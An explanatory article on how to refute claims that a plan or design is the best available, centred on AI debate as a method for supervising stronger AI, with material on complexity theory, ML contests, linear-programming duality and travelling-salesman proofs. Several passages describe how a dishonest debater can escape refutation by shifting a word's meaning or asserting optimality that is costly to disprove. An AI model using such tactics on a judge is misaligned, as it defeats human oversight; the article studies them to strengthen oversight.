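# Refuting the claim that a plan or design is the best available

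## AI debate and the claim that nothing better exists

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue over a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. Developers train the debaters to win. If one debater makes a false statement, the other can criticize it, and proponents hope the judge can follow the criticism even when the judge could not have answered the question alone.

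Many questions people would like to ask a powerful AI are about finding the best option, such as the best treatment plan, chip design, or approach to proving a theorem. A debater who answers "build this one" is also claiming that no other available design is better. This is an optimality claim. The debater who makes it is the claimant, and the debater who contests it is the challenger. The direct way to refute the claim is to produce a specific alternative that is better, but finding one can be as hard as the original task.

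### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the game in five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

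Nobody assigns the debaters a side, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Once training is over, the system can stop after step 2 and give its answer. A user who then asks for the best design gets a design that no opponent has challenged, so any assurance that it is the best has to come from the debates held during training.

The method depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in a particular setting as an empirical question. If it does, they expect both debaters to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium, where neither debater could do better by changing strategy alone. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) explains that the judge votes against any debater caught in a lie, so if lies are easier to refute than truths, the best debaters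 never lie. It also draws a corollary from the original approach, that when one debater cannot refute the other's argument, the judge may take that failure as reliable proof of the other's position. Claims that a plan or design is the best available rely mainly on this corollary.

The 2018 paper contains one supporting experiment, in which a neural network judge had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, and the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. Honesty had a real advantage, but the game was small enough for a standard search program to play well with 10,000 trial playouts per move, so finding the refutation took little computation.

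### Alaska, Bali and a move in Go

The paper's running example starts with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska. The judge can't tell much from this answer alone, because a better destination may well exist. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so he is ahead. Alice replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns.

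A judge can feel certain too early, so certainty is not a reason to end the debate. After Bob's opening, a judge who had forgotten about the passport might have thought Bali was obviously right. One statement later, the judge might have considered Alaska settled if they had never heard of expedited service.

Alice also cannot switch to a new answer. If she responds to Bali with "Wait, no... Hawaii!", she should lose, because Bali was already enough to refute Alaska. Hawaii may be better than both, but that does not support her original claim. Bob only had to show that Bali was better than Alaska, not that it was the best place. Alice does have one honest defense, which is to argue that Alaska and Bali are too dissimilar to compare with confidence. Bob would then need an advantage of Bali that Alice could not offset with an advantage of Alaska that the judge finds incomparable.

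Irving and colleagues argue that if the judge can rank any pair of destinations, two rounds are enough to find the best one. If Alice names anything less than the best, Bob names something better and wins, so a perfect Alice opens with the best destination. The judge makes a single comparison, however many destinations there are. They contrast this with amplification, a related proposal in which a human splits a question into subquestions for an AI to answer. There, the depth of the tree of subquestions has to grow with the logarithm of the number of destinations. A million destinations, paired off as in a knockout tournament, would need about twenty levels.

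Experiments would have to settle whether real judges can rank pairs reliably. The argument depends at least as much on the assumption of "perfect play", which means that Bob names a better destination whenever one exists.

If AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for Go, chess and shogi, presents a Go move as the best one, an observer cannot assess that claim unless they are roughly as strong as AlphaZero. The remedy in the paper is to have a second copy of AlphaZero play a countermove and the two copies continue to the end of the game, when even a novice can see who has the higher score.

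Under perfect play, a win after the proposed move shows that no better move existed, because nothing is better than winning. A loss doesn't show that a better move existed, because every other move might have lost too. To refute the claim that the proposed move was best, the challenger would need a move that wins. With vacations and chip designs, even a good result usually can't show that nothing better existed, because no result counts as a "win" that nothing could exceed.

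### The logical form of an optimality claim

Two things have to be fixed before an optimality claim means anything exact: the option set, which is everything that counts as available, and the measure of value, which is the rule by which one option counts as better than another. The claim that x is the best then reads:

for every y in the option set, value(y) ≤ value(x)

A single y in the option set with value(y) > value(x) refutes the claim that x is the best option. Computer scientists call such a y a witness, meaning a short piece of evidence that settles the matter once someone presents it. Proving the claim requires ruling out every other option, so showing that x beats a thousand rivals is not enough if others remain.

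Complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require, sorts yes-or-no questions partly by their witnesses. The class P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a witness that an algorithm can check quickly, even if nobody can find the witness quickly. Lance Fortnow's example, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), is whether Facebook contains 300 users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which a computer can do quickly. Fortnow writes that nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. The class coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has a witness that an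 algorithm can check quickly.

"Does any option in the set beat x?" is an NP question if the options have short descriptions and an algorithm can compute their value quickly. "Is x the best?" is the complementary question, so it is in coNP, and a better option proves that the answer is "no".

To analyze debate, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast algorithm and ask which questions it can answer with a given number of statements. A judge working alone can answer questions in P, and one that checks a witness from a single AI system can answer questions in NP. With two debaters making one statement each, the judge can answer questions of the form "there exists an x such that, for all y, the judge accepts", where Alice picks x and Bob picks y. In the vacation debate, the judge accepts if x is at least as good as y. Any finite list with a consistent ranking has an option that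 nothing beats, so the purpose of the debate is to get Alice to reveal which one. Each further statement adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of statements can grow with the size of the question, the judge can answer questions in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and any amount of time.

Whether finding a witness is harder than checking one is the P versus NP problem, which was still open in December 2026. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some witnesses are easy to check and hard to find. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a related hardness conjecture, then raised it a point when both companies proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Neither answer would decide any particular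 case. As Fortnow points out, P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and P ≠ NP could be true even if programs work well on the problems people care about.

### Three costs

Contesting an optimality claim involves three kinds of work, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing:

- finding x, which falls to the claimant;
- finding a better y, which falls to the challenger;
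- checking y against x, which falls to the judge.

If exactly one of 1,000,000 options beats x, and the options are listed in no particular order, the challenger has to go through them one at a time. Lov Grover's *Quantum Mechanics helps in searching for a needle in a haystack* (1997) gives the standard figure for an ordinary computer, which is half the list on average, or about 500,000 evaluations. Once the challenger has found the better option, the judge needs only one comparison to confirm that it beats x.

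To be sure that x is the best option on the list, a claimant must evaluate all million options. A claimant who evaluates a random half and reports the best option seen will be wrong half the time. Either claimant can say "nothing on this list is better" with equally little effort.

A false claim that x is the best option is much easier to refute when many options beat x. If m options on a list of N beat x, a challenger searching in random order needs (N + 1)/(m + 1) evaluations on average to find one of them. On a list of a million, that is about 1,000 evaluations if 999 options beat x, and about two if half the list does. The false optimality claims that are hardest to refute are therefore the ones that are nearly true by rank. They may still be far from true by value, since a single better option could be slightly better than x or ten times as good.

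Suppose the challenger can run 100,000 evaluations and finds the better option one time in ten. The other nine times, the claimant wins with a false claim, even though the judge would have ranked the two options correctly if anyone had presented them. Irving and colleagues warn that a debater much stronger than its opponent may be able to lie in ways the opponent cannot refute, and they suggest using the same model for both sides. That doesn't help here, because even when the debaters are identical, asserting that nothing is better takes less work than finding the better option.

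An unordered list is the hardest case, and most real option sets have some structure that a clever search can exploit. But a set can have structure and still have no known efficient search. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debater who claims that a large number has no factors. The debater divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that each interval is empty. Both debaters can learn from a fast test that the number is not prime, so they know that one of these claims is false. To win, the challenger must identify the false claim. If the number is the product of two large random primes, nobody knows an efficient way to do that, even though checking a proposed factor would take only one division.

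In their 2018 argument, Irving and colleagues allow the debaters "arbitrary computational power", so Bob, the challenger, can make 500,000 evaluations as easily as one. If a better destination exists, he finds it, and the judge only has to compare the two. Irving and colleagues acknowledge this idealisation in their list of what the theory leaves out, and they call the complexity results only analogies.

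How far real systems fall short of that ideal is partly a guess. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that a computational intelligence, however superhuman, is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as every problem in NP. Typical cases may be easier.

Later theory has reduced some of the work that debate requires. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that, for any function a circuit of s gates can compute, the judge needs to inspect at most log(s) + 3 bits of the debate, or about 23 bits for a million gates. This bound doesn't cover the debaters' work.

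In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with no computational limits. The case they consider most important for safety is an AI proposing a plan and arguing that it will have the desired outcome. A long enough argument could establish that the plan works, but this would not show whether another plan would work better. The main guarantees of the 2025 protocol, whose designers call unlimited debaters a "too-strong assumption", are for problems where both "yes" and "no" answers have checkable proofs. A false optimality claim always has a checkable proof of "no", but nobody knows of a general reason why a true one should have a short proof of "yes".

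Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human debaters at OpenAI, said in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan that a debater's win is evidence for its answer only if the opponent brings up all the relevant criticisms. If the answer is "Alaska is the best destination", the relevant criticism is that Bali is better, and Bob can only raise it if he thinks of Bali.

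## Stating the claim so that it can be refuted

Suppose Bob does think of Bali. Alice can still answer that Bali wasn't available, that she meant the best place for hiking, or that Bali is no better once the traveller pays for the flight. If her original claim didn't specify these things, the judge can't tell whether she is explaining the claim or changing it to avoid being refuted.

Designers can do the same. Take a claimant who says of a small language model that "no better architecture exists for this model at this training budget". An architecture is the layout of a neural network, meaning the kinds of layers it has and how they connect. Before anyone argues, the debaters and the judge need to agree on:

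- the option set;
- the measure of value;
- the budget and the date at which an option counts as available;
- what happens in a tie;
- whether "best" means best in expectation or best in outcome.

### What each item prevents

OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest, which opened in March 2026, shows what fixing these items involves. Entrants competed to train the best language model whose code and weights together fit into 16 megabytes, in under ten minutes on eight H100 chips. Models were scored by the average number of bits they needed to encode each byte of unseen text. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) analysed the submissions in *Parameter Golf*. In six weeks, the best verified score fell from 1.2244 to 1.058 bits per byte.

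The technique that stood out most was mixing the neural network's predictions with those of an n-gram model, essentially a table of how often short sequences occur. Even among the 429 strongest entries, those that used one version of this technique scored 0.080 bits per byte better on average. A claimant who never defined "architecture" can reply that a lookup table isn't part of one, and can say the same of a new way of cutting text into units or a new number format for the weights. That reply would have had little force in the contest, where anything that fitted the limits was an option.

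People can also agree on "bits per byte" and still measure different things. The contest's original scoring cut the test text into blocks, so a model had to predict the start of each block with almost no preceding text. Entrants switched to a sliding window that supplied 960 units of preceding text each time, which improved the score by 0.032, about a fifth of the contest's total progress, with no change to the model. If the claim doesn't specify the scoring method, the claimant can attribute any challenger's lead to scoring, sometimes correctly.

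"This training budget" needs a number because one architecture's lead over another can depend on the budget. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the LSTM, an older design, needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, to reach one level of loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. To reach a lower level, it needed 29 times as much. In *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026), by contrast, an ordinary transformer's lead over a recurrent one shrank from 0.014 to 0.001 bits per byte as the budget grew.

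The budget also needs a tolerance. No two designs use exactly the same resources, so a claimant can nearly always object that the alternative used more of one, such as operations, parameters or minutes. *Revisiting the Shape Convention of Transformer Language Models* (2026) used a workable rule, keeping its alternatives within 0.5% of the standard designs' parameter counts, with training computation closely matched or lower.

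Whether a later discovery refutes the claim that nothing better was available depends on what "available" means. The best Parameter Golf entry before the deadline scored 1.058, and an entry submitted on May 1, after the deadline, scored 1.057. If "available" means that someone had already submitted the model by the deadline, the late entry doesn't refute the claim. If it means that someone could have built the model by then, the late entry probably does, since the same chips and data existed the day before. A claimant who hasn't chosen between these meanings can dismiss every new discovery as unavailable at the time.

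A rival design that only ties with the claimed best refutes the claim that it is the only best design, but not the claim that nothing is better. Exact ties are rare in training, because the same design gives slightly different results with each random seed, the number that sets a run's random choices. It helps to fix the margin by which a rival must win, because without one a claimant can dismiss any lead as noise. Mintlify's *Record submissions*, a guide for contest entrants, lists a minimum improvement of 0.005 nats, a unit of loss, with enough runs to show the improvement at p < 0.01.

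When results vary with the random seed, "best" can also mean either the best expected result or the best single result. Suppose three runs of the claimant's design give losses of 2.36, 2.37 and 2.38, while three runs of a rival give 2.33, 2.39 and 2.42. The claimant's design has the better average, 2.37 against 2.38, but the rival produced the best single model. A claimant who hasn't specified which meaning applies can cite averages against this rival and a lucky run against the next. In the contest, entrants who searched through seeds for a good one risked disqualification. The problem is worse with one-off plans, because usually only one is carried out and nobody sees how the others would have turned out.

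### Best possible, best of a family, best of those tried

Even with these items fixed, the architecture claim could be any of the following, from strongest to weakest:

1. **Best possible.** No design that trains within 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations has an average loss on this test text more than 0.005 nats below this one's, whether or not anyone has thought of it.
2. **Best of a described family.** No transformer with 6 to 30 layers, one of eight listed widths and one of five listed types of attention beats this one by that margin at that budget.
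3. **Best of those tried.** None of the 40 designs that the claimant trained between March and May beats it by that margin at that budget.

Any working design that keeps to the budget and beats the margin refutes the best-possible claim, even if a researcher invents it ten years later.

Only a better member of the family can refute the claim that a design is the best in its family. An LSTM or a 31-layer transformer with a lower loss doesn't refute it, because neither belongs to the family. This family has 25 × 8 × 5 = 1,000 members, so a well-funded claimant could train them all. Any dispute will probably be about which networks belong to the family. Many Parameter Golf entrants ran some of their layers more than once, so a network might store 20 layers and execute 35. Whether that network belongs depends on which number "layers" refers to, and a claimant who decides this after seeing that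 the network has a lower loss has an incentive to exclude it.

To refute the claim about designs already tried, the challenger must use the claimant's records to show that one of the 40 designs scored better or that the claimant made a scoring mistake. A new design can't refute this claim, because the claim covers only those 40.

The claim that a design is the best of those tried is easily mistaken for the claim that it is the best possible. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public race to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the least time. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 successive records between May 2024 and March 2026, as the time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 before it started falling again. A commenter on that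 post had thought that progress had saturated. In May 2026, djdumpling (2026) reported in *modded nanoGPT WR* that a change to the attention layers had helped cut another 0.6 seconds from the record, bringing it to 81.2 seconds. This result shows that the previous record, though the fastest so far when it was set, was not the fastest possible.

### When there are several criteria

A model's users may care about its size as well as its loss, since smaller models need less memory. An alternative that is better on both refutes the optimality claim, whatever weight anyone puts on each. An alternative that is better on one and equal on the other also refutes the claim, provided the one that improves has some weight. Economists say that both kinds of alternative Pareto-dominate the original.

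In real comparisons, often neither design is better on every measure. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) compared ordinary transformers with looped ones, which reuse the same layers. At equal training computation, the looped models had 27–32% fewer parameters, but their loss was 0.001 to 0.008 nats higher.

A weighted sum of loss and parameter count can settle which model is better if the claimant fixes the weights before seeing the rival model. A claimant who chooses them afterwards can choose weights that give the desired result. At one budget, the looped model had a worse loss than the ordinary one but 127 million fewer parameters (344 million against 471 million). If 100 million parameters are worth 0.01 nats, the reduction is worth 0.0127 nats, which outweighs the worse loss, and the looped model refutes the claim that the ordinary one is best. If 100 million parameters are worth only 0.0005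 nats, the reduction is worth about 0.0006 nats, which doesn't outweigh the worse loss, and the claim stands.

Training the looped model on 8% more text brought its loss 0.0073 nats below the ordinary model's. It was then better on both criteria, but it had used 8% more computation, so it exceeds a strict computation budget.

An alternative that is better on only one criterion does not refute the claim that a design is best. A tiny model will beat almost any design on size, but it may be useless. Without agreed weights for the criteria, however, a claimant can dismiss serious alternatives in the same way, as Alice could by arguing that Alaska and Bali are too dissimilar to compare. Claimants can also fall back on the weaker claim that no alternative beats their design on every criterion. That is true of a great many designs, including the tiny model if nothing smaller predicts as well. Parameter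 Golf avoided these problems by making size a limit. Entries earned no credit for being smaller than 16 megabytes, so only the prediction score counted.

### Does the alternative compete?

In policy debate, a contest for school and university teams, one team defends a plan and the other may propose a counterplan. Cheshier explains in *Counterplan Permutations* that the counterplan must compete, meaning that it must give the judge a reason to reject the plan. This test excludes alternatives that sound excellent but are irrelevant to the plan.

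A counterplan can compete because nobody could carry out both proposals. It can also compete because doing both would be worse than doing the counterplan alone:

value(plan and counterplan) < value(counterplan)

The 3NR's *Digging Into The Debate Theory Archives* (2021) reprints a 1987 chapter by Thomas Hynes, a university debate director, with an older formula for this test. It uses the benefits B and costs C of the affirmative plan (a) and the counterplan (c):

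(Ba − Ca) + (Bc − Cc) < (Bc − Cc)

If the numbers are the same on both sides of the inequality, the counterplan's terms cancel and leave Ba < Ca. The formula then covers only plans that do more harm than good on their own. Valuing the combination as a whole also covers cases where two good proposals interfere with each other. Hynes adds that even when the two proposals exclude each other, someone still has to show that the counterplan is more desirable.

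The standard reply to a counterplan that doesn't compete with the plan is "do both", which debaters call a permutation. In an example from NFHS's *Counterplans in Policy Debate*, the plan replaces water supply lines and the counterplan pays for water filters. A town could do both and have even safer water, so the filters are no reason to reject the new pipes.

Some counterplans only appear to force a choice. Cheshier describes one that would develop a cure for AIDS and outlaw the other team's plan. The cure is worth far more than most plans, but developing it doesn't require the ban, so the other team can answer that both the plan and the cure should go ahead. A challenger makes the same mistake by answering the architecture claim with an ordinary transformer trained on cleaner data. The claimant can train their own architecture on that data too, and the challenger then has to show that the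 ordinary transformer would still be ahead.

A tight budget can force a choice between options that could otherwise be combined. An n-gram table could be added to almost any network, but in an entry already at its 16-megabyte limit, the network has to shrink by as many bytes as the table takes up.

Debaters restrict the reply "do both" so that it can't save every plan. The combination must include the whole plan and can add only elements of the counterplan. In Cheshier's example, the plan is to build nuclear power plants, and the counterplan is to ban them to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. The plan's defenders might reply that they would build the plants and also hold a disarmament conference, which was in neither proposal. Many debate theorists reject such replies because defenders could answer almost any objection by inventing an addition.

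Replying "do both" can also undermine an optimality claim. In policy debate, the reply defends the claim that the plan is worth adopting. But if the claim was that new pipes alone are the best option, and pipes with filters were in the option set, the claimant has named a better alternative, as Alice did when she switched to Hawaii. The reply doesn't undermine the original claim only if that claim was about one component, such as which pipes are best whatever else the town does.

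### Pinning down the word "available"

Written definitions don't remove all ambiguity, because they contain ambiguous words too. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates between people that OpenAI ran in 2019. One debater defended the correct answer to a tricky physics question and the other defended a worse one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time, but dishonest debaters kept finding ways to avoid being refuted, and shifting the meaning of a phrase was one of the hardest to stop.

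One debate question was about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater used whichever meaning the honest opponent wasn't attacking. Explaining this in a few hundred characters didn't work reliably, and the judge couldn't simply punish ambiguity, because honest debaters are ambiguous too.

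The team's remedy was cross-examination. The system saves a copy of each debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later question that copy about what it meant. The copy has no record of the debate after that point, so it can't fit its answer to the latest attack. The opponent can ask several times and show the judge any contradiction. Human debaters can only approximate this, for example by questioning a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate.

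Suppose the claimant says that no better architecture is available at this budget, so there is no point in looking further. The challenger has a new design that does better. If the challenger presents it straight away, the claimant can say that "available" meant "already published". The challenger should first ask the earlier copy whether "available" includes unpublished designs that would train within the budget. If the copy answers yes, the new design refutes the claim. If it answers no, the claim covers only published designs, and the challenger can argue that the lack of a better published design doesn't make it pointless to look further. If the copy sometimes answers yes and sometimes no, the challenger can quote both answers.

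Cross-examination establishes what the claimant meant, which may not be what the person asking for the architecture needed. In a comment on the writeup, Barnes was less sure how to define the original question, since the asker may not have worked out what it means. *Debate update*, a December 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano, assigns the task of defining the question to a "question-definer", who explains the wording without seeing the debate. For the architecture claim, the natural question-definer is whoever will pay for the training run. That person may never have considered whether unpublished designs count, so the debaters need to ask them before either side has a design to defend.

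Stating the claim precisely doesn't help a challenger who has good reason to think that a better design exists but can't name it. The claimant can keep splitting the set of options in half and denying that either half contains a better design, as someone could with the possible factors of a large number. The challenger has to guess each time which denial is false. If one design in a million is better, it takes about twenty halvings to reach a single design, and the challenger will guess right every time in about one in a million debates.

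## Asking for a proof that nothing better exists

A challenger who suspects that a better option exists but can't name it can ask the claimant to prove that there isn't one. This is a fair demand for some kinds of problem, in which every true claim of optimality has a short proof. The mathematician Jack Edmonds built a research programme around such proofs, and in *Minimum Partition of a Matroid Into Independent Subsets* (1965) he called the idea the "principle of the absolute supervisor". The supervisor asks an assistant for the best solution and for information that makes it easy to verify that nothing is better. The principle puts no limit on the effort of finding that information, and Edmonds wrote that the assistant "might have to kill himself with work" to do so.

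### A proof in one line

Suppose a workshop makes x units of one product and y units of another. The first earns 3 per unit and the second earns 2. Each unit takes an hour, the workshop has 4 hours, and it has material for only 3 units of the first product. Fractions of a unit are allowed. The problem is then:

maximise 3x + 2y, subject to x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 3, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

A claimant says that the best plan is x = 3 and y = 1, which earns 11. There are infinitely many other plans, so nobody can try them all. The claimant instead doubles the first constraint and adds the second:

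2(x + y) + x ≤ 2 × 4 + 3, which simplifies to 3x + 2y ≤ 11

The left side is the workshop's earnings. Every plan that meets the constraints satisfies this inequality, so 11 is an upper bound on what such a plan can earn. The claimant's plan earns 11, so no plan that meets the constraints is better.

This is a linear programme, because the measure of value and the constraints only add up multiples of the variables. The same kind of proof works for every linear programme. The claimant multiplies each constraint by a weight and adds the results. In the lecture notes *COS 330*, Weinberg (2025) gives two conditions for the sum to yield a bound. No weight may be negative, since multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. Each variable's coefficient in the sum must also be at least as large as its coefficient in the measure of value, or the sum could understate a plan's value.

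Looking for the weights that give the lowest bound is a second linear programme, which mathematicians call the dual of the first. With weights u and v for the workshop's two constraints, it reads:

minimise 4u + 3v, subject to u + v ≥ 3, u ≥ 2, u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0

Any u and v that satisfy these conditions give a true bound, which is called weak duality. By strong duality, if the original problem has a finite best value, some choice of weights gives a bound exactly equal to it. Here u = 2 and v = 1 give 11. So a claimant who correctly says that a plan is the best for a linear programme can always prove it by listing one weight for each constraint.

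The judge checks that the plan satisfies the constraints, that the weights meet the two conditions, and that the plan's value equals the bound. With 1,000 variables and 1,000 constraints, this takes about two million multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second. The judge doesn't need to know how the claimant found the weights.

Such a proof can also answer objections that sound convincing. In an example from Weinberg, a shop has 3 oranges, 10 bananas and 6 strawberries, and the plan that earns the most from smoothies makes $27 and leaves one banana unused. Adding five times the limit on oranges to twice the limit on strawberries shows that no plan earns more than $27. The unused banana therefore doesn't mean the shop could earn more, though a challenger could present it as a sign of waste.

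The proof covers only the problem as written. If the workshop could buy material for a fourth unit of the first product, making four of those and none of the second would earn 12. A challenger who knows a supplier should therefore dispute the constraint x ≤ 3 rather than the arithmetic, which is correct. Many optimality claims have no constraints to add up. Nobody has a formula for the loss that a neural network will reach after training, so someone who claims that no better architecture exists can't offer a proof of this kind.

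### The shortest tour through 85,900 cities

In the travelling salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. A tour can't use a fraction of the link between two cities, so duality alone rarely proves that a tour is the shortest, though it can provide most of the proof. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) presents a proof that one tour is the shortest possible. The "cities" came from a chip-design problem at Bell Laboratories, according to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*.

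The method first allows a tour to use a fraction of a link, such as half, which turns the problem into a linear programme. Every real tour is still a candidate, so a lower bound on the length of the fractional solutions is also a lower bound on the length of real tours. The bound is usually too low, because fractions allow solutions that no salesman could travel. The claimant raises it by adding constraints that every real tour satisfies but some fractional solutions don't. When new constraints stop helping, the claimant splits the tours into two groups, such as those that use a certain link and those that don't, and bounds each group separately.

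The certificate for the 85,900 cities contains:

- the tour, with a length of 142,382,641 units;
- 18,312 rules that every tour obeys;
- a search tree that splits the tours into groups, so that every tour falls into exactly one;
- the weights that prove a lower bound for each group.

Before any splitting, the bound was about 142,381,678, so a tour up to 963 units shorter was still possible. After splitting, every group had a bound above 142,382,640. Since all the distances are whole numbers, no tour can be shorter than 142,382,641.

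The original computation took more than 136 CPU-years (years of work for a single processor). Checking the certificate took 568.9 hours, or about 24 days, which is roughly 2,100 times less. The checking program has 6,646 lines, few enough for a person to read, and doesn't rely on the software that solved the linear programmes. The judge in the workshop could check the proof by hand, and Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson gave a proof of that sort for 49 cities in 1954, but Applegate and colleagues note that nobody can do the same for problems of this size.

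Proving that an option is the best can take much longer than finding it. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* describes a walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. Keld Helsgaun, who writes software that searches for good tours, received the data on December 10, 2024 and found a tour of 15,386,177 seconds the next day. Proving that it was the shortest took about three months and some 44 CPU-years.

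University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* puts the number of possible tours at roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes, so no proof could examine them one at a time. The Waterloo proof shows that no other order would save even one second of the walking time estimated by a route-planning program, but actual walkers might be faster on a different route.

### When the option and the bound don't meet

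Claimants often have a bound that their option doesn't reach. The difference between the two is the optimality gap, which people usually give as a percentage. If a delivery plan earns 97 and the proven upper bound for any plan is 100, the gap is 3% of the bound.

The claimant has then proved that the plan is within 3% of the best possible in the option set, but one of the other options may still be better. That may be all the judge needs, or it may be far too little, since 3% of a $2 billion budget is $60 million.

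The size of a gap doesn't show whether the option is poor or the bound is loose. In the workshop, the weights u = 3 and v = 0 prove that no plan earns more than 12. The plan that earns 11 has a gap of 1 against that bound, even though it is the best plan. The plan x = 2 and y = 2 earns 10, so it also has a gap of 1 against the bound of 11, but in this case a better plan exists.

Sometimes a plan is already optimal but the bound is too loose to show it. The University of Waterloo's *IDA8197* records that Hung Dinh Nguyen found a tour of length 22,338 through 8,197 points in February 2003. A computer proof that this was the shortest tour came in April 2017. In the meantime, a claim that the tour was optimal would have been correct but unproven.

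With larger problems, the option itself can often be improved. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* tracks the search for the shortest tour through 1,904,711 places around the world. The best lower bound dates from June 2007, when the record tour was within 0.07% of it. Since then, at least eleven new records have shortened the tour by about 1,530 kilometres. The latest, found by Yuichi Nagata in October 2025, shortened it by 44 metres. The remaining gap is 0.0471%, or about 3,500 kilometres, and nobody knows how much of that a better tour could save.

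### Where short proofs are not to be expected

Duality alone can fail to prove the true maximum even in a tiny whole-number problem. Weinberg's example is a triangle, which can be pictured as three people forming pairs, with nobody in more than one pair. They can form only one pair. A linear programme can form half of each of the three possible pairs, which makes 1.5, and by strong duality no choice of weights proves a bound below 1.5. The judge can round down to 1, because the number of pairs is whole. But with two such trios that can't mix, the linear programme reaches 3 while the true maximum is 2, and rounding doesn't help. The claimant has to add a rule that any three people contain at most one pair. Many of the 18,312 rules in the tour certificate serve a similar purpose.

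Some whole-number problems do always have a short proof that nothing better exists. Suppose ten cables connect five computers, one between each pair, and an engineer wants to sort the cables into as few groups as possible, with no closed loop in any group. A claimant sorts them into three groups and says that two aren't enough. With five computers, a group without a loop can contain at most four cables, so two groups can hold at most eight of the ten. A theorem Edmonds proved in 1965 implies that whenever a number of groups is too small for a network, counting the cables in some part of the network this way will prove it.

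There is good reason not to expect a short proof that nothing better exists for whole-number problems in general. Whether any tour is shorter than a given one is among the hardest questions in NP, meaning that every other question in NP can be translated into it. If every true claim that "no tour is shorter" had a short proof that a judge could check quickly, so would every "no" answer to a question in NP, and NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

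If they are right, some true optimality claims have no short proof of any kind, but a judge can't tell from this which ones. The size of a problem is a poor guide. The 2018 proof for a tour of 49,687 British pubs split the tours into 557,271 subproblems, while the proof for 81,998 Korean bars needed only 2,121. The team had changed its methods in the meantime, but the University of Waterloo raises the possibility that it was also lucky. A judge who rules against every claimant without a proof will therefore reject some true claims, including some that no claimant could have proved in a form the judge could check.

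### The shortest program

Some claims that nothing better exists cannot be proved at all. Suppose a claimant says a program is the shortest one that outputs a given file. A challenger can refute this with a shorter program, which the judge runs to check that it outputs the same file. But no program above a certain length can be proved to be the shortest.

Chaitin (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, calls a program "elegant" if no smaller program in the same language has the same output. The proof imagines a program P that works as follows:

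1. P goes through every possible proof from a fixed set of axioms, in order.
2. It stops at the first proof that some program Q, larger than P, is elegant.
3. It runs Q and gives Q's output as its own.

If P found such a proof, P would be a smaller program with the same output as Q, so Q would not be elegant. This can't happen if the axioms prove only true statements. P therefore searches forever, and the axioms can't prove that any program larger than P is elegant.

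If the smallest program that can go through the proofs from a set of axioms has N bits, P needs only a fixed number of extra bits, c. So the axioms can't prove a program elegant if it is larger than N + c bits. Infinitely many programs are elegant, because there are infinitely many possible files and each has a shortest program, but the axioms can prove only finitely many of them elegant.

The limit is probably low in practice. Programmers have written proof checkers for standard mathematics in a few hundred lines of code, which suggests a limit measured in kilobytes. A 16-megabyte entry in the Parameter Golf contest would be far above it. Stronger axioms can raise the limit, but the judge has to trust them.

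### The fastest program

With speed, there may be no best option at all. van Emde Boas (1975), in *Ten Years of Speedup*, surveys the consequences of a theorem that Manuel Blum proved in the 1960s. Choose any computable rule R for how large an improvement has to be, such as R(t) = 2ᵗ. Blum showed that there is a function f, which computers can calculate, such that for every program that calculates f, another program does so with:

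R(new program's time) ≤ old program's time, on all but finitely many inputs

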